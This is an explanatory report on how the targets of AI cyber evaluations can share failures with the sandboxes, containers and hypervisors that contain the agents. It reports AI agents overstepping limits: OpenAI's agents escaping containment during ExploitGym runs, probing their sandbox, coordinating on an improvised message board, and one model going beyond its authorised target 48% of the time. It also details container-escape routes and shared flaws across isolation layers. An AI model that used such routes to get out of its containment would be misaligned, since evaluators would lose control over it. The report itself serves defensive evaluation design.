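# Common-mode failure between the targets of AI cyber evaluations and the containment around them

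## What is a common-mode failure, and how can a test target share one with its containment?

A common-mode failure occurs when two or more protections fail in the same way, from one cause. The idea comes from reliability engineering, where it explains why a backup often adds less safety than its designers expected. It also applies to AI cyber evaluations, in which companies and public institutes test an AI system's hacking ability by asking it to attack target software inside a closed environment. The containment around that environment is largely software too. If it shares a weakness with the target, an AI system that discovers the weakness can use it to defeat both.

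The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, on 4 June 1996 is a well-documented common-mode failure from outside computer security. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a launcher's orientation and movement. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the backup's software tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number was too large, and the backup shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later; *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's public summary, describes the two failures as simultaneous. The main computer then treated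 diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket broke up within seconds.

The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where the number never grew so large because the rocket built up horizontal velocity at a fifth of Ariane 5's rate. The function that failed had no use after lift-off. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board put much of the blame on a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. A chip will rarely break in both units in the same second, so it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and rely on the other. But a design error is present in both units from the start, so the rule switched off two units whose hardware was healthy.

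Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides on reliability, split such an event into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic defect, here the unprotected conversion. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several items to that defect, here the identical software. Engineers can remove the defect or the property that spreads it to the backup. Rausand and Lundteigen treat "common-mode failure" as a subcategory of "common-cause failure" and say the field has no agreed definition of the latter, though the disagreement matters little for AI testing. It does matter that the stricter definitions exclude cascades, in which one item's failure brings down the next. An attacker who breaks one barrier through one flaw and the next through an unrelated flaw doesn't count either, because those are two separate failures and the second barrier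 added some protection.

### The parts of a cyber evaluation

A cyber evaluation tests an AI agent, which is a language model that can run commands, read the results and carry on for many steps. The target is the system the agent has to attack. The harness is the software that runs the test by starting the agent, passing on its commands, resetting the target and scoring the result. Containment means everything that should keep the agent's actions inside the test, including isolation layers (single barriers between the agent and the outside), network rules and supporting services. An escape occurs when the agent gains access beyond an isolation layer meant to hold it.

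*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example. Its 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and the Linux operating system. For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. It must turn that flaw into a working attack on a remote copy of the program. It can ask a controller to reset the target to a clean state before trying again. To prove success, it submits a flag, a secret value that it should be able to read only by running code with privileges it was never given. A second AI agent then reads the record to judge whether the attack used the intended flaw or a shortcut. Other evaluations replace the single program with a cyber range, which OpenAI describes as a controlled imitation of a real-world network.

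Publicly available models usually come with safeguards against misuse, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Evaluators often switch these off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this is done so that tests show what a model can do, and therefore which safeguards its release will need. OpenAI's technical report on the same events describes the aim as estimating maximal capability, and Wang and colleagues likewise disabled safeguards in their main experiments to find "the capability boundary". This makes sense for measurement, because a model that refuses to attack reveals little about what it could do for someone who had got round the refusal. But a classifier that detects hacking is also a protection, and it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as a network filter, so switching it off makes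 evaluators more dependent on containment.

### Kernels, containers, jails and hypervisors

Four kinds of software recur both as targets and as parts of containment.

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls hardware, memory and permissions, and ordinary programs must go through it for nearly everything, from opening a file to sending data over a network. Someone who takes over the kernel can usually override any restriction it enforces.

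A container is a group of processes (running programs) with a separate view of the host machine, which the host's kernel provides. The US standards agency NIST (2017) classifies containers as a form of operating-system virtualization. A container can look like a separate computer from the inside, but all ordinary containers on one host share the host's kernel.

A jail is a restricted environment that limits what a process can see and which kernel operations it can request. A hostile program therefore has fewer ways to reach any flaw in the kernel, but the kernel still enforces the limits.

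A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines, each with its own kernel. An agent that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine should therefore control only that machine. It would need another flaw to reach the host, either in the hypervisor or in something connected to it.

### Three kinds of sharing

Rausand and Lundteigen list ten examples of coupling factors, including the same software, procedures, staff and physical location. A convenient grouping for AI evaluations is shared code, shared services, and shared assumptions or operators.

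A target and its containment can share code, as in the Ariane case. Suppose an evaluation asks an agent to exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel, and the agent runs in a container on a host with the same kernel version. The containment then has the same flaw that the agent is asked to exploit in the target.

Two protections can consist of quite different software and still depend on the same service. Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of two pressure sensors connected to a single tap on a pipe. If solids plug the tap, neither sensor detects a rise in pressure, however good the sensors are. The equivalent in a test environment might be an internal server from which every container downloads software packages. That server may need its own internet connection to fetch them. An agent that gains control of it can get past both the barrier between the containers and the barrier to the internet,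 which is roughly what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a single shared service linked the separate test environments and also let the agents out.

Shared assumptions and shared operators are harder to find, because component inventories don't list them. The same two pressure sensors could also fail together because one technician had calibrated both wrongly. Ariane's software fault had an underlying cause of this kind. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification for the guidance units, so a second team writing different software to that specification might have made the same mistake. (A decade earlier, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested in an experiment whether separately written programs fail independently.) In an evaluation, an engineer who believes that the package server can only fetch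 packages may open the network filter to it and also leave it out of the monitoring. That belief would weaken both the filter and the monitor, even if they shared no code.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Running a different kernel on the host addresses a shared kernel flaw, but not a package server that the target and its containment both rely on. Adding a second package server does not help if the same person makes the same mistake configuring both.

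### How much a common cause costs

Reliability engineers have a simple way to put numbers on this, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Suppose that each of two layers fails with probability p during a test. The model splits those failures into a fraction β that comes from causes common to both layers and a remainder, 1 − β, that comes from causes peculiar to each. Then

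P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp is the probability that a common cause makes both layers fail together. The squared term is the probability that both layers fail for separate reasons, which the model treats as independent, so it multiplies their probabilities. The sum is approximate because it ignores the small overlap between these two routes. One can also read β as the conditional probability that the cause was a common one, given that a layer has failed.

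If p = 1% and β = 0, the layers are independent, and both fail in one test out of 10,000. If β rises to 10%, the common term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the independent term is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about one test in 925. Joint failure is then almost eleven times as likely as with independent layers, and the common cause accounts for over nine-tenths of joint failures. The table gives the results for other values of β, and for a third layer with the same p and the same common causes.

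| β | Both of two layers fail | All of three layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

At β = 10% the third layer adds almost no protection, because the beta-factor model assumes that a common cause always disables every layer, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out. Real common causes can disable only some of the layers, so the last column is pessimistic for a third layer that differs from the other two. Strengthening each layer also helps less when the layers share a common cause. If p falls from 1% to 0.5%, the chance that two independent layers both fail drops to a quarter of what it was, but with β = 10% it drops only to about half.

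Small differences in the chance of joint failure per test add up over a whole evaluation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks. If the figures above applied separately to each, the chance of at least one joint failure would be about 9% with β = 0 and about 62% with β = 10%. This calculation assumes the tasks are independent, which is wrong if one agent can use a weakness that an earlier one found.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods for keeping AI systems safe. Ten methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. In the second case, nine of the methods would add no protection.

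For industrial safety equipment, the checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives β values between 0.5% and 5% for the units that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. An older checklist, published by Humphreys in 1987, gives values from 0.1% with the best marks throughout to about 30% with the worst. Both depend heavily on expert judgement, and Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in the IEC checklist look arbitrary. Both also describe industrial equipment, and no one appears to have published a measured β for the sandboxes in which AI agents are tested. The 10% used above is therefore an illustration, not an estimate.

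The closest work in AI concerns models rather than sandboxes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta-factor model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They show that adding auditors with the same shared components can never reduce the chance of a missed fault below the probability that a common cause makes them all miss it. The table has the same floor, βp, so at β = 10% no number of extra layers brings joint failure below one in 1,000. But their inputs, including a common-mode share of 0.90 for an auditor from the same model family, are not measurements; they were chosen to show how the beta-factor model behaves. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. They failed together on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected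 if their failures were independent. Agents built on models from different vendors also tended to fail together, though less strongly. These results don't show how a container and a network filter will behave, but they are a reason not to set β to zero merely because two components have different names.

### Why cyber evaluations are a special case

The beta-factor model was made for equipment that wears out or contains a mistake. It fits two layers of containment reasonably well as a first approximation. The relation between containment and target is different, because evaluators want an agent to defeat the target if it can. For example, in ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, the best-performing model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks, about 17%. The figure that matters for safety is how much more likely an agent is to defeat the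 containment, given that it has just defeated the target.

In most tests, success at the task doesn't make a model more likely to escape its containment. Passing a chemistry exam, for example, doesn't involve learning anything about the computer that runs it. But a cyber evaluation tests skill at defeating software, and the containment may be the same kind of software as the target. In ExploitGym's 193 Linux tasks, the target is a kernel inside a virtual machine, with a jail around the process that the agent controls. The agent earns the flag by gaining kernel privileges and breaking out of the jail, and doing the same to the host would be an escape. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) goes further, with tests on real Linux and Windows kernels that reward an agent for reaching specified stages of control over the kernel.

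A target and its containment can run the same kind of software without sharing a flaw. Benchmarks like ExploitGym are built from known vulnerabilities in old versions, which a host with current patches should not contain. An agent that merely repeats the intended attack against such a host will fail. Patching therefore removes the most obvious form of common-mode failure, and evaluators have little excuse for neglecting it.

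A test target and its containment can also share a failure through the agent's practised skill with one family of software. ExploitGym uses a second agent to judge each attempt, partly because agents may succeed through a vulnerability other than the one they were given. An agent that can do this in the target may be able to do it in the host, through a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. The agent's skill grows with every model generation that the test is meant to measure, so a rising score on kernel tasks also gives evaluators a reason to trust kernel-based containment less.

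## Which cyber evaluations attack the same kinds of software that contain them?

Skill at attacking the Linux kernel threatens an evaluation's containment only if the containment depends on a Linux kernel. Judging an evaluation therefore requires knowing which software the agent attacks and which software contains it. Two public benchmarks from 2026, ExploitGym and SandboxEscapeBench, document both well enough for a comparison. ExploitGym's targets overlap with its own containment more or less by accident, because the software most worth testing is also what test environments run on. The overlap in SandboxEscapeBench is deliberate, since its target is the kind of container evaluators use to hold agents.

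### Target and containment in ExploitGym

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 520 involve userspace programs (ordinary programs that run outside the kernel), 185 involve V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), and 193 involve the Linux kernel. The userspace programs come from 161 open-source projects, including the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL.

The agent works in one environment and attacks a target in another, and only the target's environment holds the flag. Wang and colleagues ran each agent in a Docker container. A proxy server relayed the container's requests for Ubuntu and Python packages and for the tools needed to build V8, and it blocked all other external addresses.

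In the userspace and V8 tasks, the target is a single program running in a second container under an account with few privileges. An agent that takes control of the program can read the flag through a helper with administrator rights, without doing anything to the kernel underneath. The target and containment in these 705 tasks mostly consist of different software, but they can overlap. OpenSSL is common in software that handles network traffic, which may include the evaluator's own proxy. V8 also runs outside the browser, in server programs built on Node.js and desktop applications such as Slack (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). An evaluator who reads an agent's output in Chrome is running V8 outside the containment.

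The kernel tasks come much closer to attacking the software that contains the agent. Each target runs in a virtual machine that uses QEMU, which imitates a computer's devices, and KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that lets Linux act as a hypervisor. Inside the virtual machine, a Google tool called nsjail creates a jail, and even a process with administrator rights in the jail can't open the virtual disk that holds the flag. Since nsjail and Docker rely on many of the same kernel features, an agent that breaks out of the jail has practised what it would need to do to escape its own container.

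The virtual machine surrounds the target, though, not the agent. Wang and colleagues ran some of their experiments on virtual machines rented from Google's cloud, so an agent that broke out of its Docker container there would still have been contained by Google's hypervisor. They also used a machine with two AMD server processors, and they don't mention a virtual machine around the agents there.

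### How well the models did

Each agent had two hours and one attempt per task, with the target's standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then reran the solved tasks with the defences on. One of these defences loads code at random memory addresses so that an attacker cannot predict where it is. In each cell of the table, the first number counts successes without defences and the second counts how many of those were repeated with defences on.

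| Model | Userspace (520) | V8 (185) | Kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The other four models solved between 4 and 15 tasks each, and none of them solved more than one kernel task.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved fewer tasks than Mythos Preview overall but almost twice as many kernel tasks, so the total ranks the two leading models in the wrong order for anyone whose containment depends on a kernel. The defences also helped least against kernel attacks, where containment needs them most. Across all seven models, about 15% of userspace successes survived the defences, compared with 23% of V8 successes and 33% of kernel successes. The kernel figure is based on only 36 successes, of which 12 survived, so it could easily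 change with more data.

Scores have risen since May, but testers have also allowed models more resources. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 39.5% in June for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, and 25.95% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, which had scored 13.4% in the two-hour test. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 42.4% for the new model of that name, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (in a version with fewer safeguards) and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI tested its own two models without a six-hour limit, though it says the limit would have had little impact. By November, another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, had reached 48.5%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). Each percentage combines all three groups of tasks, so these scores don't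 show how much the kernel results have changed.

The exact maximum achievable score on a benchmark of this kind is also unknown, because Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task, and some flaws that crash a program may never allow anything worse. OpenAI later wrote in its technical report on the July incident that, across many attempts, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of those tasks may be very hard rather than impossible.

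The same figure implies that OpenAI's models had between them answered the other 700 tasks, or 78%, at least once, though some of those answers may have come by unintended routes. All the runs in the original paper together had solved 239. A score measures what one model does in one attempt, but containment has to hold against every attempt of every run, so the 78% is arguably the better guide to what containment must withstand.

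### SandboxEscapeBench makes containment the target

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, released SandboxEscapeBench with the University of Oxford in March 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark measures whether agents can break out of a container. The container runs inside a virtual machine to keep agents that escape from reaching the machines that run the test.

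The institute's evaluation software, Inspect, creates the virtual machine, places the flag in its file system, and starts a container inside it. Inspect then passes the agent's commands into the container. The agent can run any command there, in most scenarios with administrator rights inside the container. It is told that it is in a container and that its task is to get out, but not which weakness the scenario contains. An agent that reads the flag has escaped the container into the virtual machine, which still separates it from the computer that runs Inspect.

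There are 18 scenarios, each based on a documented type of weakness:

- Four concern orchestration, the software that manages many containers across machines. They involve excessive permissions, exposed internal services and flaws in the management tools.
- Eight concern the runtime, the software that starts and configures containers. Some give the container too many privileges or access to the runtime's own controls, and others use known flaws in the runtime.
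- Six concern the kernel, through known flaws or through settings that separate the container's processes too weakly from the rest of the machine.

Experts rated the scenarios by how long a security professional who knows container escapes would need, from under ten minutes at level 1 to one or two hours at level 5. In the first round, each model had five attempts per scenario and up to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) per attempt. The strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on most attempts in the six scenarios at levels 1 and 2. In the seven scenarios at level 3, each succeeded 40% of the time. Neither escaped in any of the five scenarios at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 18% of the time overall, compared with 49% for Opus.

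The easy scenarios are more worrying for evaluators than the hard ones. They are mostly configuration mistakes, which can let an agent escape a container without a kernel exploit. Marchand and colleagues point out that such mistakes turn up in hastily built evaluation harnesses.

Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Many attempts cost around a dollar. The trend in success is an average over all scenarios, and for a single weakness, attempts can fail at every budget up to some level and begin to succeed above it. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against treating a lack of successes at, say, 100,000 tokens as proof that a model cannot exploit a weakness. When they told two models what the weakness was, Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success rate on hard scenarios, while GPT-5 improved little except at small budgets.

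In the benchmark's second round, which raised the token budget fortyfold to as many as 100 million per attempt, Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five tries. The larger budget may explain some of the improvement. Mythos Preview failed only 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 the test environment had stopped responding. Agents sometimes crashed the container or the whole virtual machine, usually during an exploit. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access.

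### What "no known vulnerabilities" covers

The paper's abstract describes the outer layer as containing "the flag and no known vulnerabilities". This cannot be true of the whole virtual machine, because the container shares its kernel, so every scenario with a kernel flaw puts that flaw in the virtual machine too. The phrase makes sense for the boundary between the virtual machine and the host, which the hypervisor enforces.

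Putting the container inside a virtual machine provides real assurance against an agent that knows only published attacks. The agent should escape the container but not the virtual machine, because the weakness it used to get out of the container doesn't exist in the hypervisor. This is a modest form of design diversity, and it matches official advice. Marchand and colleagues report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with containers inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

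The phrase does not cover default passwords and careless settings, since a vulnerability list covers flaws in software, not how someone has set it up. During development, models found four unintended routes to the flag. Two used kernel flaws other than the planted one. In the other two, the agent bypassed the container by logging in to the virtual machine over the network with the management software's publicly known default credentials. Marchand and colleagues closed these routes by disabling password logins, replacing the default keys and removing kernel features and privileges that the scenarios did not need. None of the four led beyond the virtual machine. Still, the same team had configured the container, the virtual machine and the connection between them, and an oversight in one of these made the others irrelevant.

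The phrase also doesn't cover outbound traffic. The containers were connected to the internet, so an agent could have sent data out without escaping its container. This is harmless for a benchmark with planted flaws and no secrets, but a more sensitive test with the same design would need a separate network barrier.

Finally, whether a flaw is "known" depends on the date and on who has looked for it. A hypervisor with no published flaws in March may have several by summer, and a capable agent may find one before anybody publishes it. Marchand and colleagues put hypervisor escapes out of scope, so the hypervisor, which protects the evaluator, is the only layer for which SandboxEscapeBench has no success rate.

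### How much a score says about the real containment

SandboxEscapeBench scores apply fairly directly to plain containers, and Marchand and colleagues recommend treating Docker alone as insufficient by default. ExploitGym scores are harder to apply to an up-to-date host, where known flaws are patched and defences are on. The agents start from a known flaw, and the main results come from targets with defences switched off. With defences on, GPT-5.5 solved 8 of the 193 kernel tasks (about 4%), still starting from known flaws.

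But the help matters less as models improve. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in the two-hour test, 69 of them through a flaw other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 captured 210, including 90 that way. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In a few cases it judged the supplied flaw unusable and searched the program for another. By September the evidence was stronger. OpenAI says that Astra discovered and used two zero-days during a related test on V8, and that expert assessors found it could write exploits that gain extra privileges on hardened operating systems.

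Tests without supplied flaws support the same conclusion. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, describes the company's FrontierCyber suite as real, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, two and a half times as many as the 34 solved by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's ExploitGym score was only 1.4 times Sol's, so an evaluator who used ExploitGym to estimate how much harder Astra would be to contain could have greatly underestimated the difference.

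The pressure on containment depends not only on an agent's skill but also on whether the agent uses that skill against the containment. The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped during ExploitGym runs, suggests that failing to beat a target matters at least as much here as beating it. The agents had improvised a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI concludes that the difficult tasks were a significant factor in leading models to probe their sandbox.

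A model can be better at hacking and yet less likely to go beyond its authorised target. After the incident, OpenAI tested whether models do this when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra, the stronger hacker, never did. This is encouraging about Astra, but it is a poor reason to relax the containment, because evaluators also test unfinished models whose behaviour nobody has measured yet. It would be safer to take the 198 tasks out of routine runs, or at least to monitor agents most closely when they work on those tasks.

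Neither the target software nor the containment software depends on the model's score or intentions. The table compares the two for each group of tasks.

| Tasks | Target | Containment | Shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, userspace (520) | One program in a container | Docker container and network proxy around the agent | None by design; possibly a library such as OpenSSL in the proxy |
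| ExploitGym, V8 (185) | V8's test shell in a container | Docker container and network proxy around the agent | None by design; V8 itself if the evaluator's tools run on it |
| ExploitGym, kernel (193) | Linux kernel and a jail, in a virtual machine | Docker container around the agent; QEMU and KVM around the target | Linux kernel |
| SandboxEscapeBench, orchestration and runtime (12) | Software and settings that run the container | Virtual machine | Little code, but one team configures both |
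| SandboxEscapeBench, kernel (6) | The virtual machine's Linux kernel and its settings | Hypervisor | Linux kernel, if the hypervisor is KVM |

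## How different are containers, jails and virtual machines underneath?

Most of the isolation layers that evaluators put around AI agents run on Linux, and containers, jails, gVisor, Firecracker and QEMU/KVM all depend on the host's Linux kernel to contain the agent. They can differ greatly in how much of that kernel the agent can reach and in what other software lies in between. But one flaw may still break two layers on the same host, whether it is in the kernel, the code that imitates a virtual machine's hardware, a networking library or the processor.

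### Containers and jails

Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls, of which Linux has about 350. Processes in an ordinary container make these calls to the host's kernel, as other programs on the host do.

Docker starts its containers through a small program called runc, which turns on several kernel protections. Namespaces let the container's processes see only their own files, network connections and list of running programs. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time the processes can use. A filter called seccomp blocks chosen system calls, but Docker's default blocks only 44, as Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift note in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (2020).

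A jail uses the same protections as a container, with different settings. nsjail, the tool that wraps ExploitGym's kernel targets, also combines namespaces, control groups and seccomp. The host's kernel enforces all three.

Putting a jail inside a container is still worth doing, because the jail can block system calls that the container allows, which keeps the agent from reaching any flaws behind them. But if both allow a call, one flaw behind it is enough to defeat both layers.

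Containers also share the program that starts them, which in many agent sandboxes is runc. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a runc flaw, known as Leaky Vessels, that let a specially prepared container reach the host's files. Updating the kernel would not have removed the flaw, because it was in runc itself.

### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This second kernel is an ordinary program called Sentry, which handles most of the container's system calls itself. In the version that Anjali and colleagues examined, Sentry supported 237 system calls but could make only 53 to the host. A separate process opens files for it, so an attacker who took over Sentry could not directly read the host's disk. Google wrote Sentry in Go, a language that rules out most of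 the memory errors behind attacks on the Linux kernel, which is mostly in C.

This makes gVisor an example of design diversity within one product. An agent normally has to find a flaw in Sentry and then another in the Linux kernel, and the two share little code. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation*, a guide to running AI agents on the cluster software Kubernetes, makes the stronger claim that the container "never directly touches the host kernel". The word "directly" matters, because Sentry handles many of the container's requests by calling the host kernel itself. In principle, the right request could trigger a flaw in that kernel while Sentry works exactly as designed. The filter and namespaces that should contain a compromised Sentry are also part of the host kernel.

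gVisor's dependencies also change with its settings. *Cloud Hypervisor vs gVisor*, a comparison by the cloud company Northflank, explains that the default mode needs no hardware virtualization but another mode uses KVM. If an inventory lists only "gVisor", an evaluator can't tell from it whether a flaw in KVM matters.

### Virtual machines that use KVM

A virtual machine's own kernel handles most of the agent's system calls without involving the host. The host runs the virtual machine using two pieces of software, KVM and a virtual machine monitor. KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, uses the processor's virtualization features to run the guest (the system inside the virtual machine) and takes over when the guest attempts something it cannot do alone. The virtual machine monitor is an ordinary program that creates the machine and imitates its disks, network cards and other devices.

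QEMU, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor are monitors that commonly run on KVM. They differ most obviously in how many devices they imitate. In *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021), van Rijn and Rellermeyer counted more than 40 in QEMU, 16 in Cloud Hypervisor and 7 in Firecracker. Each imitated device is code that must handle whatever the guest sends it, so fewer devices mean fewer places for a flaw. *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of Amazon's paper on its monitor, gives the monitor's size as about 50,000 lines of Rust, which, like Go, prevents most memory errors.

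Firecracker's launcher also puts the monitor into a jail made of namespaces, control groups and a strict seccomp filter. An agent that takes over the monitor still has to escape this jail, but one that takes over the host kernel through KVM does not, because KVM runs inside the kernel that enforces the jail.

Kata Containers wraps containers in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Northflank describes it as an orchestration framework rather than an isolation technology, since it relies on a separate monitor, such as QEMU or Firecracker, to run the virtual machine. An evaluator might run the agent under Kata and the target under Firecracker on one server. If Kata is set to use Firecracker, both share a monitor. If it is set to use QEMU, the monitors differ, but a single flaw in KVM could still break the isolation of both.

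### Other hypervisors, seL4 and separate machines

Xen, Microsoft's Hyper-V and VMware's ESXi do not use KVM. Xen is a small hypervisor that runs beneath every operating system on the machine, with one privileged virtual machine, usually running Linux, to manage the others. Hyper-V is arranged similarly, with Windows in the privileged virtual machine. VMware wrote its own kernel and device code for ESXi. All three have had serious flaws of their own, but a flaw in KVM would not affect them. Xen is only partly independent, because it often uses QEMU to imitate devices.

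seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it manages memory, processor time and communication between programs and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to programs outside the kernel. It has roughly 10,000 lines of code, and in 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. It also stops at the kernel, and an evaluator who wants to give an agent ordinary Linux tools would have to run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, with a monitor and drivers that the proof does not cover. A flaw in the monitor would be less serious than on Linux if the monitor had few permissions of its own. Neither ExploitGym nor SandboxEscapeBench uses seL4, so there is little practical experience to go on.

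Separate physical machines share the least. If the agent runs on one computer and the target on another, they have no kernel, monitor or processor in common. Both may run the same version of Linux, but a kernel flaw helps the agent attack the second machine only if the agent can reach the flaw over the network. The machines still share the network, the systems that manage them, and the people who configure them. This setup also needs more hardware and takes longer to reset.

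### Which parts they share

The matrix shows what each technology relies on to contain an agent. The networking library is libslirp, which gives a virtual machine or container network access without administrator rights on the host.

| Technology | Host kernel | KVM | QEMU device code | libslirp | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker container or jail | Linux, reached directly | No | No | In some set-ups without administrator rights | Shared |
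| gVisor | Linux, reached through Sentry | In one mode | No | Not for its own network code | Shared |
| QEMU/KVM | Linux | Yes | Yes | In one networking mode | Shared |
| Firecracker | Linux | Yes | No | No | Shared |
| Kata Containers | Linux | Usually | If QEMU is the monitor | Depends on the set-up | Shared |
| Xen | Usually Linux, in the privileged machine | No | Often | Possible through QEMU | Shared |
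| Hyper-V, VMware ESXi | Windows; VMware's own | No | No | No | Shared |
| seL4 | seL4 | No | Depends on the monitor | Depends on the set-up | Shared |
| Separate physical machine | Separate copy | Not shared | Not shared | Not shared | Not shared |

Two layers that rely on the same component in any column can fail together, but the matrix does not show how likely that is. For instance, when a container runs inside a KVM virtual machine, the guest and the host both have a Linux kernel, possibly the same version with the same flaws. An agent in the container can reach most of those flaws only in the guest kernel. To attack the host kernel, it has to go through KVM or the limited set of system calls that the monitor makes. How much shared code the agent can reach therefore matters more than how much there is.

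### How much host-kernel code each one runs

Anjali and colleagues, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measured how much of the host's kernel each technology still runs. They ran four workloads (computation, networking, memory allocation and file writing) on plain Linux, in ordinary containers, in gVisor and in Firecracker. Each ran for ten minutes while a tool recorded which lines of kernel source code the host executed. They subtracted the activity of an idle machine as well as they could and combined the lines from all four workloads.

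| Platform | Host-kernel lines run | Share of 806,318 lines | Host system calls allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Linux | 63,163 | 7.8% | All of about 350 |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 9.6% | 36 |
| Ordinary container | 90,595 | 11.2% | All except 44 |
| gVisor | 91,161 | 11.3% | 53, or 68 with the host's networking |

All three isolation technologies ran more host kernel code than no isolation did, partly because the host kernel has to connect virtual networks, check limits and, for KVM, run the guest. gVisor ran slightly more than an ordinary container, even though it has its own kernel.

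For common-mode failure, the overlap in the host-kernel code that each system runs matters more than the total amount. Anjali and colleagues' counts for each workload imply that ordinary containers also ran 87–89% of the host-kernel lines that gVisor ran and 72–77% of those that Firecracker ran. In the computation test, Firecracker ran about 6,000 lines in the kernel's main KVM directory, while containers ran 16. Moving an agent from a container to Firecracker thus removes some dependencies on the host's kernel code but adds one on KVM.

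However, code that runs is not necessarily exploitable. A program in a container chooses most of the values it passes to the kernel, whereas a Firecracker guest has far less control over the calls the monitor makes. In the memory test, the kernel function that sets up new memory regions ran over a million times for containers, 5,382 times for gVisor and 3,741 times for Firecracker. Anjali and colleagues say that short tests of this kind give only a hint about security. The study dates from March 2020, ran gVisor in its non-default KVM mode and didn't measure QEMU.

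Later measurements ranked the technologies differently. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer recorded which host-kernel functions each platform used and weighted them by how likely attackers were to exploit them. Firecracker scored worst, behind even QEMU, and ordinary containers scored close to best. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer do not recommend replacing virtual machines with containers on this basis, because their metric measures only the width of the boundary with the host and ignores how many barriers an attacker has to pass.

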